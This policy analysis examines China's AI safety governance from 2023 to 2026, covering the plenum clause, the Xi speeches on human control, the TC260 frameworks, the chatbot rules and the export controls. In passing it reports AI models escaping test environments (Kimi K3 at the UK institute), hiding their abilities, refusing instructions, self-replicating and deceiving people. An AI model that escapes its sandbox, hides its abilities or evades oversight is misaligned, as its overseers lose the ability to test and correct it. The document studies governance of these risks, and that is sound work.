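Of the officials who spoke, Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the CAC, had the most practical authority. On 12 August 2024 he told Xinhua what the Decision meant for his agency's work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent misuse, including leaks of personal information, false information and violations of intellectual property, and to strengthen China's own large models and computing capacity.

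Zhuang's answer suggests that the CAC first saw the clause as an extension of its existing work. The agency did not necessarily ignore extreme risks, since four weeks later TC260 included loss of control in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Did scientists' warnings produce the clause?

Sheehan makes the strongest argument that scientists contributed to the clause. He traces growing concern about AI safety first among elite scientists, who often advise the government, and then in official texts. He does not claim that any scientist persuaded the leadership to add the clause.

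The timing fits his account. When the drafting group first met, in December 2023, Yao, Xue Lan and their coauthors had been publicly warning of extreme AI risks for about six weeks. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, in the middle of the comment period. A week later Yao and Xue's university, Tsinghua, published a Chinese translation, introduced by *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). Any Chinese official or adviser could then read it easily, three days before the drafters counted the suggestions.

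On 17 July, while the plenum was meeting, the state news agency Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. According to Concordia AI, the article cited the Science paper. It almost certainly came too late to influence the clause, unless the clause was among the last 27 revisions. But it shows that journalists at Xinhua, which also writes internal reports for the leaders, had come across the scientists' argument before the Decision became public.

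Expert advice could have reached the drafting group through several of its members. Ding Xuexiang leads the Party commission above the science ministry, which Xue Lan advises, and Cai Qi now chairs the commission above the CAC. Wang Huning heads the CPPCC, the national advisory body. Advice from Xue or Yao would have had to pass through only a few people to reach one of Xi's deputies. But members of the Standing Committee together oversee most of the Chinese state, so a lobbyist for almost any policy could find a similar route.

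The wording gives the case little support. The clause contains none of the scientists' distinctive requests, such as safety cases or red lines, and does not mention that AI might escape human control. The drafters described AI regulation in general terms that they might have used for any hazardous industry.

A good alternative explanation is that the drafters were only turning an existing position into a domestic task. China Media Project traces the idea of AI safety regulation to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, before the drafting group existed. Scientists could have influenced the initiative, but that would need separate evidence.

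An agency may have asked for the clause, as the CAC apparently did before the Central Committee's 2020 call to regulate recommendation algorithms. The clause comes directly after one on cybersecurity, which is also the CAC's field. Officials at the CAC or another of the 55 bodies involved in the research could have proposed an AI regulatory system to strengthen their own position, whether or not they were worried about extreme risks.

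Foreign governments may also have mattered. The study materials that Ng describes cite foreign laws, standards and summits. By 2024 officials could see other major powers setting up ways to regulate AI and may have concluded that China needed its own. Chinese scientists probably helped officials understand these developments, which would be a different kind of influence from persuading them that AI might escape human control.

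These explanations are compatible. A ministry official might have read about Yao's warnings, noticed the new British and American institutes, and seen an opportunity for his own department. By early 2024 such an official could propose a clause on AI safety without seeming eccentric, partly because of the scientists. But there is no good evidence that the clause would have been left out without them.

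The 7 May draft would be the most useful missing document. If the clause first appeared after the comment period, someone outside the drafting group likely suggested it, and the scholars who read the draft would be obvious candidates. If the May draft already contained the clause, it more likely came from the research reports or the interviews with ministers.

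## Testing expert influence on the wording about human control

The official wording about human control is easier to trace than the plenum clause on AI, which is too general to attribute to anyone. Some of the wording is specific enough to compare across documents, and experts published one phrase before any leader used it.

The science ministry's expert committee included the phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control") in the ethical norms of September 2021. The phrase appears again in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative two years later and in his speech to WAIC in July 2026.

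### The documents in order

On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international governance, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. It says developers should keep AI under human control, but much of the document is about access to the technology. China opposes using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, and wants developing countries to have a larger say.

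The table lists the main texts in order. Sheehan translated the wording of the norms and the Initiative. The wording of the WAIC speech comes from the official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

| Date | Text and issuing body | Wording on control | Known expert link |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms; science ministry's expert committee | AI "always under human control" | Experts wrote it; Xue Lan chaired the committee |
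| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative; Xi | AI "always remains under human control" | Same Chinese clause as the norms; drafters unknown |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0; TC260 | A future AI might compete with humans for control | Specialists from outside government contributed |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0; TC260 | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Laboratories, universities and companies contributed |
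| January 2026 | Xi's speech at a Politburo study session | "Technology going out of control" | Yu Xiaohui of CAICT lectured |
| 16 July 2026 | Essay in the Party's top theory journal | Human control includes human judgment and power (Arcesati's summary) | None known |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | "Inherent and secondary risks"; "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" | Terms match the norms and the Framework; drafters unknown |
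| 13 September 2026 | Essay by Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | AI threatens "political security"; a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities | None known |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0; TC260 | "Preventing loss of control" | CAC bodies, research institutes and companies |
| 15 September 2026 | Foreign ministry statement | Prevent AI from "getting out of control" | Cites Framework 3.0 |
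| October 2026 | Commerce ministry remarks on AI export controls | Controls help keep AI under human control | None known |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi's remarks to Trump in Shenzhen | AI "always remains under human control" | None known |

The second of the four points in Xi's July speech was about risk. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end he added the line on loss of control (失控). In the official English version, countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese wording is closer to a rule that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures.

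The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the phrases on human control and on inherent and secondary risks but omits the line. As with the January speech, anyone who relied on the summary would have missed Xi's most direct remark about the danger.

Chen Yixin's essay, published in a magazine that the CAC manages, devotes much more space to threats from abroad. Cowhig (2026) translated the opening in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. In it, Chen quotes Xi's instructions and arranges Xi's past statements on AI under eight headings. Chen then lists six risks, the first of which is that hostile forces will use AI to spread political rumours. On cyberattacks, he names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber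 threat warning*, does not claim that anyone has used them against China.

Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect Chinese data, and that countries ahead in AI might restrict technology in the name of national security. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

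On 14 September, after American executives had called for slower AI development, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Channel NewsAsia, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The next day he called for stronger safeguards against AI getting out of control. NDTV reported that China's deputy UN representative, Sun Lei, urged caution with military AI that month to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

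### What would count as influence

Five kinds of evidence would support a claim that experts influenced one of these texts:

1. An expert used the idea or phrase earlier.
2. The wording is so unusual that officials probably did not arrive at it separately.
3. The same person worked on the expert's text and on the official one.
4. A letter, internal report, lecture or draft shows that the advice reached the people responsible.
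5. The official wording changed in a way that other causes do not explain.

Experts must have used a phrase before officials did to be its source, but earlier use alone proves little. A record of experts submitting the wording to officials would come close to proof. Unusual wording and personnel shared between expert and official bodies can narrow down where a phrase came from, but an official who borrows an expert's words may already have made the decision for other reasons.

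### Earlier expert use

Nearly every text in the table passes this test. The norms preceded the Initiative by 25 months, and Gao Wen and his coauthors wrote about uncontrollable AGI three years before TC260 described a future AI competing with humans for control.

Chen's essay has several precedents too. In 2025 a scholar of international relations at Tongji University argued that China should treat existential risks from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Later that year an expert at a leading national security think tank warned that people could lose control of AI and that technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Sun Lei's remark about miscalculation resembles that expert's warning about misjudgment. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin had already warned of AI-enabled attacks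 on critical infrastructure in the London statement they signed in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR.

But almost every text passes this test, so passing it isn't very informative. By 2026 Chinese experts had said so much about AI that an official could hardly name a danger none of them had mentioned.

Official use of the word "controllable" also came before the expert writing. Xi used it in 2018, so the experts who wrote about human control in 2021 were developing a theme he had already approved.

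### How distinctive the wording is

The clause from the norms, which is 16 Chinese characters long, appears unchanged in the Initiative and the July speech, so coincidence is unlikely. Whoever drafted the Initiative probably took the clause from the norms or from another text that drew on them.

However, similar language already existed elsewhere. Diplomats had discussed human control of autonomous weapons for years, and in a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons systems to stay under human control. By 2023, the foreign ministry could therefore have regarded the phrase as its own.

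The meaning of the clause also changed. The leadership adopted the committee's words but left out the users' rights that had made them specific. In the norms, the clause follows a list of these rights, such as the right to stop a system at any time. In the Initiative, it is a duty of developers, alongside making AI more explainable and predictable. In July 2026, Xi made it the goal of a system of laws, monitoring and emergency response.

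The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is stronger evidence. TC260 had used "inherent" for a category of risk since 2024, and by September 2025 it divided AI risks into inherent, application and derivative types, according to Geopolitechs. "Derivative" and "secondary" both translate the same Chinese word, 衍生.

Geopolitechs describes inherent risks as faults in the technology, such as biased training data or a model whose answers nobody can explain. Application risks come from how people use AI, including fraud and help with weapons. Derivative risks are the indirect effects, such as job losses, heavy electricity use and a self-aware AI that escapes human control.

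A leader speaking about AI in general terms would have little reason to divide its risks this way, so whoever drafted Xi's speech probably knew the Framework or had read something based on it. In the same sentence, Xi called for preventing "abuses and malicious use", which covers part of the category of application risks, though he did not mention that category by name.

The wording may also have come from a source other than the Framework. In January 2026 Wu Jiangxing, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity conference that generative AI has an "inherent" flaw because the limits within which it is safe are uncertain, Global Times reported. He attributed this partly to ordinary vulnerabilities in the computers that run AI. The term was therefore also in use among security engineers, who were not necessarily thinking of an AI that resists its makers.

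"Loss of control" is less distinctive. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so it drew two meanings from general usage. In the first, a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first meaning includes ordinary malfunctions, such as a broken lift. An official and a scientist can therefore use the term without having the same danger in mind.

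Xi's phrase "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) matches half of a principle that TC260 added to the Framework in 2025, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". He also said AI should be a "trusted tool", which resembles the other half. This is suggestive, but officials normally use the verb 防范 before a risk, so the match could be a coincidence.

After July, officials and experts were clearly borrowing from Xi. TC260 opened the preface to version 3.0 with a long passage copied word for word from his speech, without quotation marks, and added that it was looking for the right answers to the four questions he had asked about AI. The English table of contents now uses "secondary" for the third type of risk, as the translation of the speech does, but the heading for the corresponding remedies still uses "derivative". An editor seems to have updated one and missed the other.

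Guo's statement of 15 September, as quoted by ETV Bharat, follows the end of Xi's speech almost clause by clause, from AI's "incredible speed" to the need for safeguards, and repeats Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks. Scholars also helped explain the speech, and three days after Xi gave it, state television featured Yao Xu of Fudan University in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Later statements that repeat Xi's wording are therefore not separate evidence that experts were persuading the leadership.

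By October the commerce ministry was using human control to justify restrictions on AI exports. The phrase had originally referred to a person's right to switch off a service. The restrictions may be fairly limited, since Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of Chinese open-weight models.

### Shared people and documented advice

Xue Lan is the clearest personal link between the norms and the Initiative. He chaired the committee that wrote the norms. That committee advised the ministry whose vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, represented China at Bletchley about two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. Wu was a former AI researcher at a leading Chinese university, according to Sheehan. Xue and Wu could have passed the committee's phrase to the people drafting the Initiative, but nobody has published the drafters' names, and neither man is known to have been involved.

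The July speech is linked to the Framework through institutions. The CAC guided the work on the Framework. Cai Qi, who chairs the Party commission above the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, who leads the one above the science ministry, both attended the speech. If Xi's staff asked the CAC for material, as would be expected for a speech on AI governance, its officials could have supplied the two types of risk from the Framework. In that case, the experts who worked on the Framework would have influenced Xi's wording without advising him, and perhaps without knowing it.

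Chen's essay also appeared in a CAC publication, one day before TC260 released version 3.0. That shows only that the CAC was willing to publish his views.

No text in the table has a documented submission behind it. The January speech comes closest because Yu lectured at the same session, but his lecture is unpublished. Expert influence is also hard to trace because Xi does not usually cite advisers. Chen attributes the guiding ideas of his essay to Xi, as a minister is expected to do, so readers cannot tell whether an expert helped him with it.

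### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 explains why the leadership took up AI risk in 2023. Chinese discussion of the subject grew quickly that year, and in June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on it with Chinese and foreign scientists. But the committee had published its phrase about human control 14 months before ChatGPT appeared. Most likely, ChatGPT made officials want a position on AI risk, and they could use one that the science ministry's experts had already written.

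The Party's older interest in "controllable" technology explains why the phrase was easy to accept. But the older meaning concerned national security and sovereign control over AI, so it does not explain the word "human". A system can be controllable in the older sense if Chinese companies make its chips and the state can inspect it, even if it sometimes fails to follow its users' instructions.

Diplomatic advantage explains much of the Initiative, which gave China its own position shortly before Bletchley. It also explains the setting of Xi's July speech. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 29 countries had signed an agreement the day before to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi was offering developing countries an alternative to American leadership. Chinese leaders had been warning foreign audiences for some time,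 and a country that is behind in AI gives up little by warning against unrestrained competition. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior leaders did so at Davos in January 2025.

However, diplomacy is a poor explanation for the January 2026 speech, which Xi gave to the Politburo in private. It also doesn't easily explain why the foreign ministry left the line on loss of control out of its English summary of the July speech. If Xi had included the line mainly to impress foreigners, his diplomats would have had good reason to keep it.

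Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, puts more weight on the progress of Chinese models. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, she argues that decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that these models are approaching the frontier, she argues, China has to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to be a credible leader. Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out at the time of the conference. In August it got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials could no longer regard such behaviour as an American problem. The progress of Chinese models explains the stronger emphasis in 2026, but not why Xi endorsed human control in 2023 or why TC260 wrote about loss of control in 2024.

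Chen's essay names American models with strong hacking abilities, so they are the best explanation for its cyber passage. They probably also helped bring about the new dialogue with Washington. ChinaTalk described AI safety as "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda" in May 2026 because of Mythos. The scientists' London warning is a less convincing source for Chen because its signatories worried mainly about groups with limited skills, whereas he wrote about what "some countries and organizations" could do. But Xi had already spoken in January, before Mythos was released, of technology going out of control.

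These causes explain most of the timing, but not the wording of the human control clause in 2023 or the division between inherent and secondary risks in 2026. Leaders responding to events could have described AI risk in many other ways. In both cases they used words that an expert group under a government agency had already published, which suggests that experts had some influence on how the leadership described the problem. This is not evidence that experts convinced the leadership that the problem existed.

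### What Xi means by control

The specialists in DigiChina's forum drew different conclusions from the July speech. Rebecca Arcesati was the most cautious about Xi's meaning. She noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, but she thought the explicit reference to loss of control probably meant AI systems misbehaving. She also suggested that the word "inherent" could reflect concern about safety flaws in model design.

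But she thought it was unclear whether Chinese leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Part of her reason was the essay in the Party's theory journal, which, taken at face value, suggested to her that the Party was moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. She contrasted this with the Western focus on existential risk from superintelligence.

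The two ideas are closer than that contrast implies. Yao, Xue and their coauthors had also warned that people might give up control voluntarily. A society that did this would have lost human control in the essay's sense, even if no machine had rebelled.

The Framework only slightly clarifies the word "inherent" in Xi's speech. When Xi spoke in July, the risks TC260 called inherent included bias and poor explainability, so the word need not refer to disobedient AI. Two months later, TC260's section on model flaws described models that hide their abilities or refuse instructions. Xi's speechwriters might have had such behaviour in mind, but they could equally have meant more ordinary faults such as bias.

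Lu was more willing to see a change in the leadership's attitude. She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly with other subjects, but Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also paid more attention to AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and whether it would lead to action.

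Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. In a separate newsletter, she presented tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases as part of China's long-term competition with the United States. On this view, Xi might want control because he wants China's AI industry to grow steadily, whatever he thinks about superintelligence.

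The Chinese wording of the speech gives some support to the view that Xi meant advanced AI. He tied measures against loss of control to the speed of technical progress, which makes less sense if he meant politically unacceptable chatbot answers. But he also encouraged open-source AI in the same speech, and nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Even if he shared the scientists' fear of uncontrollable systems, he had not accepted that it counts against open release, as many of them would argue.

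Arcesati suggests settling the question by watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of the industry. The export controls that followed in the autumn do not settle it because, as she had said in July, such restrictions might come from real concern about alignment or from fear of losing valuable technology.

### The view that academic debate has little effect

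In September 2025, Geopolitechs was more sceptical about experts' influence. It reported that academics and prominent commentators were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had become much more cautious and many of these discussions seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. It also said that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260's annual Framework.

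Much of the evidence fits this view. No text in the table includes the scientists' distinctive requests, such as safety cases or a fixed share of research spending for safety. Zeng Yi made another such request in an interview with the People's Daily (2026). He said that training AI with human feedback would very likely fail for superintelligence, and that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush humanity into disaster.

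The Central Committee's newspaper printed this, but officials have not repeated it. When American executives asked for a slower pace in September, China Daily called their proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that Beijing was issuing severe warnings of its own at the same time. The critics objected to a plan they thought would exclude China, so they were not directly answering Zeng. Even so, a Chinese official would have found it harder to endorse his advice after that week.

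Geopolitechs' argument applies less well to technical experts. TC260's contributors include people from universities and laboratories, so academics who have little success with articles and conference speeches may still affect policy by helping to write the Framework. Xi used two of the Framework's risk categories ten months after Geopolitechs made its assessment.

Recursive self-improvement may be a better test of that route, because TC260 raised it in the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework and Xi did not mention it in his July speech. If he later uses TC260's wording on it, the Framework will be a more likely source than a general concern about AI.

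## How far official statements bind the state

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must stay under human control, but his speech gave Chinese companies no new duties. Companies that offer companion chatbots do have to obey the rules on them that took effect two days earlier, though foreign readers noticed the speech far more.

Official texts can have three kinds of force. Some give companies legal duties, which regulators can enforce. Some give officials political duties, which their superiors can enforce through promotion or punishment. A few create obligations to other states. Many Chinese statements about AI risk have only political force, and some have none.

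### From law to initiative

Laws passed by the legislature rank highest, followed by State Council regulations and then by the rules of ministries and agencies such as the CAC. A lower text may not contradict a higher one. Where no higher law sets a fine, an agency may generally impose no more than 100,000 yuan, the maximum in the CAC's 2023 draft rules on generative AI.

Most Chinese AI rules come from agencies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey for the law firm Han Kun, describes a system of agency rules and less formal documents built on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. According to the survey, this system is largely in place, although China still has no general AI law.

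The first six rows of the table are ordered from most to least legal force. The other four are not part of this ranking.

| Text type | AI example | Whom it binds | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | State bodies, in general terms | None for the AI article |
| State Council regulation | Regulations on technology imports and exports, the basis for AI export controls | Exporters | Fines, confiscation of earnings, possible prosecution |
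| Departmental rule | Measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Companies that offer these services | Liability for providers, including under higher laws |
| Mandatory standard | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content | Companies that generate or distribute such content | Correction orders and penalties under related rules |
| Voluntary standard | GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services | Nobody directly | None, but a service that fails its tests may struggle to register |
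| Framework | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nobody | None |
| Party decision | Third Plenum decision of July 2024 | Party members and the bodies they run | Party discipline; damage to careers |
| Five-year plan | Plan for 2026–2030 | Ministries and local governments | Poor assessments, mainly where the plan sets a target |
| Leader's speech | Xi's speech of July 2026 | Officials, politically | No fixed sanction, but ignoring it is risky |
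| International initiative | Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 | Nobody | None |

The Party decision is seventh in the table only because the table begins with legal texts. In practice it outranks any agency's rule, and an agency would be expected to change a rule that conflicted with it.

A text's rank is also a poor guide to how much it requires. The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal status in the table, but Concordia AI found that the law's AI article creates no new duties for developers. Chinese officials have so far been most explicit about extreme risks in non-binding texts, such as TC260's voluntary Framework, which discusses loss of control at length.

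### A rule on chatbots and a plan for the world

The rules on human-like AI services are an example of a binding text. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, and they took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the other agencies were the economic planner, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuous emotional interaction.

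Providers of AI companion services in China may not offer children virtual partners or family members, and they need a parent's consent before serving a child under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They are liable if they do not comply, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

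The agencies softened the draft before they issued it, much as they had with the generative AI rules in 2023. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final version exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots. It also drops a requirement for a person to take over the conversation in an emergency. AI Safety in China concluded that the agencies had removed requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale, while strengthening the protection of children.

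A company can therefore tell whether the rules apply to it, what they require, when they take effect and which agencies can enforce them. But the rules are designed to address emotional dependence, self-harm and harm to children, not an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, is closer to what the scientists wanted. Its 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, a global system for sharing information about threats, and more research into how AI models reach their answers. It also proposes safety guidelines for open-source developers.

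The plan is not binding, so a developer can ignore it without penalty and a foreign government cannot accuse China of breaking it. Concordia AI pointed out that it was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that it names no Chinese body to carry it out. MIRI nevertheless attributes the plan to the foreign ministry, which published it on its website. Publication there makes the plan good evidence of China's diplomatic position but does not make it a commitment.

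China has accepted more formal commitments when they concern cooperation, as in the July 2026 agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society, the organisation is mainly meant to provide infrastructure and build capacity in developing countries. Its members have not agreed to limit what their AI developers may build.

### How a Party decision binds officials

A Central Committee decision works through the people who run the state and does not directly create legal duties for companies. Almost all senior officials are Party members, and the Party's constitution requires members to carry out its decisions. Those who refuse can face penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion. For officials who neglect a decision, the more common risk is a poor assessment and a stalled career.

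The leadership first has to turn the 2024 decision into tasks. After an earlier reform plenum in 2013, it divided that plenum's decision into 336 measures and assigned them to agencies. The Central Committee set a 2029 deadline for completing the measures in the 2024 decision. An agency that receives a task may draft a regulation, ask for a new standard or run a trial. Companies have a new legal duty only if the agency, the State Council or the legislature issues a binding rule.

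The list of assignments for the 2024 decision is not public, so outsiders do not know which agency has to set up the AI safety oversight system. Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the CAC, explained the clause to Xinhua a month after the plenum, which suggests that the CAC is responsible for at least part of the system.

Officials have many tasks besides AI safety, and their superiors do not weigh them all equally. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in 2026, reported for Asia Society that regional leaders are consistently assessed on job creation, growth in businesses and the tax base, innovation and social stability. AI safety is not on this list, although an AI accident that caused public unrest would presumably hurt a leader's assessment on stability.

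A mayor can therefore improve three of the four measures by attracting an AI laboratory, but could harm the same three by asking it to delay a model for more testing. Graylin's account is based on conversations rather than an official scoring sheet, but it helps explain why a political duty to oversee AI may have little effect outside Beijing.

The government also uses five-year plans to assess officials' performance. Since 2006, the plans have distinguished between "binding" targets, which the government assigns to ministries and provinces, and "expected" targets, which it hopes the economy will meet. Binding targets usually cover measurable outcomes, such as carbon emissions or grain production. It is much harder to show that officials have failed to keep a general promise to improve AI governance.

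### What followed the 2024 call for AI safety oversight

The central government acted fairly quickly on emergency planning. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety/security alongside older subjects such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide for companies on responding to AI incidents, including harmful content, data security problems and cyberattacks. The guide divides incidents into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

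Under TC260's guide, companies are to prepare response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. They may have to suspend a service or retrain a model. Concordia AI found that the guide closely follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents and does not mention loss of control. A company could use the same procedures if a model escaped from a test, but TC260 did not write them for that situation.

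The legislature adopted the new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The Central Committee had set the plan's direction the previous October, when it recommended stronger AI governance and better laws, policies, rules on applications and ethical guidelines. It also listed AI among newer fields, such as data, biology and the deep sea, where China should strengthen its national security capacity. AI safety thus has a place in national planning, but the recommendations set no measurable goal for it. The Committee was more ambitious about spreading AI through the economy.

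Standards have advanced the most. TC260 has a working group on AI safety and a list of priorities, and officials are drafting a mandatory standard for agents. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. A commission official said that China intended to build security measures into development. Such standards could eventually cover models before their release.

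Spending is harder to trace because the central government publishes its budget by ministry and broad purpose, with no separate figure for AI safety. Laboratories and universities receive public money for safety research, but no published total shows whether that funding has grown since the plenum.

The largest gap is that no regulator has clear power over frontier models. The CAC can withhold registration only from services offered to the public. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to evaluate advanced models, but Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

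Triolo thinks China has deliberately built a network of safety institutions, and that foreigners have been wrong to look for a single institute. In his view, institutions in Shanghai build the technical tools for testing, while those in Beijing work on standards and governance. China has managed other strategic technologies this way. But evaluators can find a dangerous model without having the power to stop its release, so someone would still need that power.

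By late 2026, the 2024 clause had been followed by plans, procedures and standards, but no authority was known to have the power to inspect and halt a frontier model. Officials still have until 2029 to implement the clause. It is unclear how much of the activity so far the clause caused, since Chinese agencies were already writing AI rules and would probably have continued without it.

### Open models and the calls to slow down

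Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models, which Chinese leaders would have good reason to restrict if they expected AI to escape human control soon. Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, a month after Xi's speech. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin at WAIC that the government was not pressing them to keep their models closed.

Chinese leaders could consider loss of control a serious future danger and still think that today's models are safe enough to release openly, so open release does not prove that their warnings are insincere. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investment and talent. Open release also lets other people run the models, which matters when a company has too few chips to serve its users while training the next model.

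Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less helpful, according to Channel NewsAsia. But Kimi K3 got past a British test environment in August, which made it harder to argue that the danger lay entirely in the future. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may respond by sorting such models into tiers with different rules.

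China's response to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 is another test of how far official statements bind the state. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had called for a more moderate pace of frontier development. The state newspaper China Daily compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Another state newspaper, the Global Times, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering".

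The Global Times did not dismiss the danger, arguing that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide. A country that is behind also has a reason to reject an equal slowdown, because it would preserve the leader's advantage. The proposal came from company executives, so Beijing had no offer from the American government to accept.

Chinese officials are not known to have made a counter-proposal, though a worried government could have suggested a limit that applied to both countries or a joint test that models had to pass before release. Channel NewsAsia reports that China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates. In 2026 Beijing was instead pushing to bring AI into every industry.

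The Chinese state can delay AI products. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules. But that delay affected public launches, not the training of more capable models, and the CAC's main concern was what the chatbots would say. There is no public case of the government holding back a Chinese model because it might escape human control.

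### The October 2026 export controls

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment on the proposal, but the ministries ordered exporters to start registering transfers of these technologies immediately, before sending anything abroad.

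Companies already had to register when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared on 20 November, but the proposed bans and licences had not taken effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this kind of registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that the ministries wanted better information before deciding what to license.

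The ministries' proposed export bans include AI that can write and adapt malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The listed abilities include escaping from test environments and self-replication, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Chinese and foreign scientists had named unapproved self-replication as a red line in Beijing in 2024. But they wanted developers not to build such systems at all, while the ministries proposed only to ban their export, so a Chinese company could still develop one at home without breaking the rule.

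The ministries would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the second threshold.

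This appears to be the first time Chinese ministries have proposed a numerical legal definition of the most capable models. The proposal uses the thresholds only to determine which exports need permission, but a safety regulator could use them to decide which models need testing before release.

The proposed controls would leave Chinese companies considerable room to operate abroad. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface, because the provider would keep the technology. However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deployment of restricted models overseas. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences.

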